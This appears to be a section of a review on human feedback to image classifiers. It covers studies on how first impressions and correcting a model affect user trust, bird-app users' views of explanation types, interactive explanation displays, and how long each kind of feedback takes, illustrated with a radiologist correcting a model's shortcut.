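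First impressions had more influence in an earlier experiment by Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*. They gave 110 students a tool that searched 30 cooking videos for actions and ingredients. The students used it to check whether the cooks followed rules, such as a limit on how many days a week they could use pineapple. Some students began with rules that showed the tool's strengths, and others with rules that exposed its weaknesses. Those who saw the strengths first made more mistakes in checking the rules than those who saw the weaknesses first, apparently because they trusted the tool too much. But the students who saw the weaknesses first underestimated how well the tool detected the things it was good at.

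The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. In the face experiments, people saw the whole photograph and could judge the box without trusting the model. The students needed the tool to decide which videos to watch, so their trust in it affected what evidence they saw. They also chose their own searches and could not correct the tool's answers. A radiologist who marks X-rays one at a time is much like the people judging faces. If she uses the classifier to search an archive for more faulty cases, her first impressions could matter more.

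### Trust after giving feedback

Correcting a model may also change what people think of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs with boxes from a simulated face detector. One group deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, believing the system would learn from this between rounds. The other group only said whether each result was right, and believed the answers would go to the researchers.

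The people who corrected boxes trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, whether its accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent, stayed at 80 or fell from 90 to 70. People noticed when the system improved, but the improvement had no significant effect on their trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing a mistake takes effort and makes the mistake easier to remember. If so, a radiologist who has spent an hour marking faults might keep rejecting correct answers from a model her work has improved.

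Later work by the same team makes this result less certain. The two groups in the 2020 study differed both in what they did and in whether they thought the system was learning. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated these differences by comparing four groups, two of which used data from the 2020 study. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes had a worse impression of how the system had changed over time than people who only answered right or wrong, but the two did not differ significantly in their trust or their estimates of the system's accuracy. The abstract nevertheless reports that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy.

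The team also ran two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, on a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants edited the list of five words that had contributed most to each prediction, which did not reduce their trust. Every group thought the program was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80 per cent. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people see editing a word list as bringing the model closer to their own thinking, and moving a box off a tree as just correcting an obvious mistake. They did not test this directly, and the tasks differed in other ways. For example, the word list explained the prediction, while the face box was part of the prediction.

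Pesenti and colleagues asked whether correcting a model lowers trust. Comparing the groups in the 2025 face experiments could not show whether it does, because everyone in them gave corrections.

### What users of a bird app wanted

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They showed each person one correct and two wrong identifications, with four kinds of explanation. They had made the explanations themselves because they had no access to Merlin's model. Fourteen people liked prototypes best. The table summarises the main reactions.

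| Explanation | What people liked | What they complained about |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Some found it intuitive and useful for spotting mistakes | Too coarse, and no reason why a region matters |
| Similar training images | Easy to understand and to compare with their own photograph | No sign of which features the model used |
| Named concepts | Similar to how birdwatchers reason, and open to checking one by one | Concepts too general, numbers confusing |
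| Prototypes | Visual, and similar to how birdwatchers compare parts of a bird | Cluttered on a small screen, some of them ambiguous or dull |

A common remark about the saliency maps was "It's just highlighting the bird". Several of the complaints are relevant to correction, because people need to see which feature the model used before they can tell it to ignore that feature.

Three participants wanted to use explanations to give feedback to the developers. One suggested tapping a prototype's region to report that it was not part of the bird, which is similar to the feedback ProtoPDebug collects. Another wanted to say which of the example birds looked most like the one in the photograph. The third expected that users who learned from the explanations would supply better data, but worried that a convincing explanation could lead them to confirm a wrong identification and pass the mistake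 on to the model. All three had a strong background in AI, so it is unclear how many ordinary users would volunteer corrections.

Many more people, 14 of the 20, wanted to learn to identify birds better themselves, which probably affected their preferences. A prototype showing a bird's wing bar helps someone learn to identify birds, but a radiologist checking whether a model relies on a shortcut needs to see the prototype showing a hospital tag. Participants found prototypes of birds' feet uninteresting because feet distinguish very few species, and Kim and colleagues would leave such prototypes out of the app. In a display for correcting the model, leaving out features that an expert finds irrelevant could remove the evidence of the fault.

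### Why preference is weak evidence

People may prefer an explanation because it makes them feel that they understand the model. In the cooking study, Nourani and colleagues asked the students to predict whether the tool would match particular video frames to a search. Students who had seen explanations were more confident than those who had not, but about as accurate (59.9 per cent compared with 60.1 per cent). Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found that people without technical training rated their understanding of a model lower after it was examined. Their 147 participants used SHAP explanations in a spreadsheet-like display. Buçinca and colleagues' study of meals found that people could prefer one explanation and catch more mistakes with another.

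The people in the Merlin interviews also judged drawings of explanations, without using them for a task. The drawn prototypes matched sensible parts of the birds. Real prototypes might have been less popular, because prototype networks sometimes match patches that have no meaningful relation to each other.

A display can also be useful because it takes more work. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) had 24 people try saliency maps, concepts and prototypes, each in four versions. The first was static, the second had a slider that hid less important parts, and the third linked the explanation to named parts of the bird when the user pointed at it. In the fourth, people could change features of the bird, such as wing colour, and watch the prediction and explanation change. The researchers asked people to rank these four versions, so the study does not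 show whether they preferred saliency maps, concepts or prototypes.

People preferred the version with named parts to both the static version and the editable bird. Half of the 24 participants found the editable bird overwhelming, since six features with two settings each gave 64 possible pictures, but 20 found it useful for understanding how the model reasoned. The static concept chart confused 16 people, and six participants used the editable bird to work out what an explanation meant. In 61 of 72 trials, people changed one feature at a time and changed it back before trying another. A radiologist should test a suspected hospital tag the same way, so an editable display might serve her better even though it was less popular. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend allowing only one change at a time, which would keep the display useful and make it less confusing.

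Preference still matters when feedback is voluntary, because people who ignore a correction method give no feedback. In Bogani and colleagues' sparrow experiment, more than a third of the people who could edit concepts never did.

### How long feedback takes

The available times cover quite different amounts of work, from one image to a whole model.

| Feedback | Measured time | What it affects |
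|---|---|---|
| Moving a box of fixed size | At most 6 seconds | One image |
| Checking face boxes and correcting some of them | About 9 seconds per image | One image |
| Removing unwanted concepts from a list of ten | 34 seconds | Every image, for one class |
| Deleting prototypes of colour patches | 33.6 minutes | Every image |

The six seconds were a time limit, and Pesenti and colleagues excluded 6 to 8 per cent of responses as missing or too late. The nine seconds are an upper estimate from the 2020 study by Honeycutt and colleagues, in which participants took 14 minutes on average to complete 90 photographs and the questionnaires. Only 18 of the photographs contained mistakes, and the average includes people who corrected nothing.

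Neither figure measures the time needed to paint an exact outline. If a rough box is good enough, marking 2,000 X-rays would take 3 hours and 20 minutes at six seconds each, compared with nearly 17 hours at 30 seconds each. A rough box would probably work for a hospital tag, which is usually rectangular and has little around it. An irregular shadow next to a bone would need more careful painting.

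The closest evidence on how long it takes to tick a concept on a single image comes from Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment, whose times work out to roughly two seconds per concept, including the time to predict the model's answer. Removing a concept from the whole model takes far less work than correcting it on thousands of images, if the model already has that concept. Otherwise, someone must first collect images to define it.

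Judging an altered image takes only a yes or no, so it should be faster than painting. If each one takes five seconds, 1,000 images would take about 83 minutes. But the radiologist has to compare both images in full, because a generator may have slightly changed the bones as well as the tag. A hasty yes would then add a wrong label to the training data.

The time spent giving feedback also doesn't include the time needed to discover the fault. The researchers told participants to look for faces or colour patches, or suggested removing unrelated concepts. Without such a hint, a radiologist might have to open dozens of X-rays before finding one with a tag, and even then she may not see anything wrong with it.
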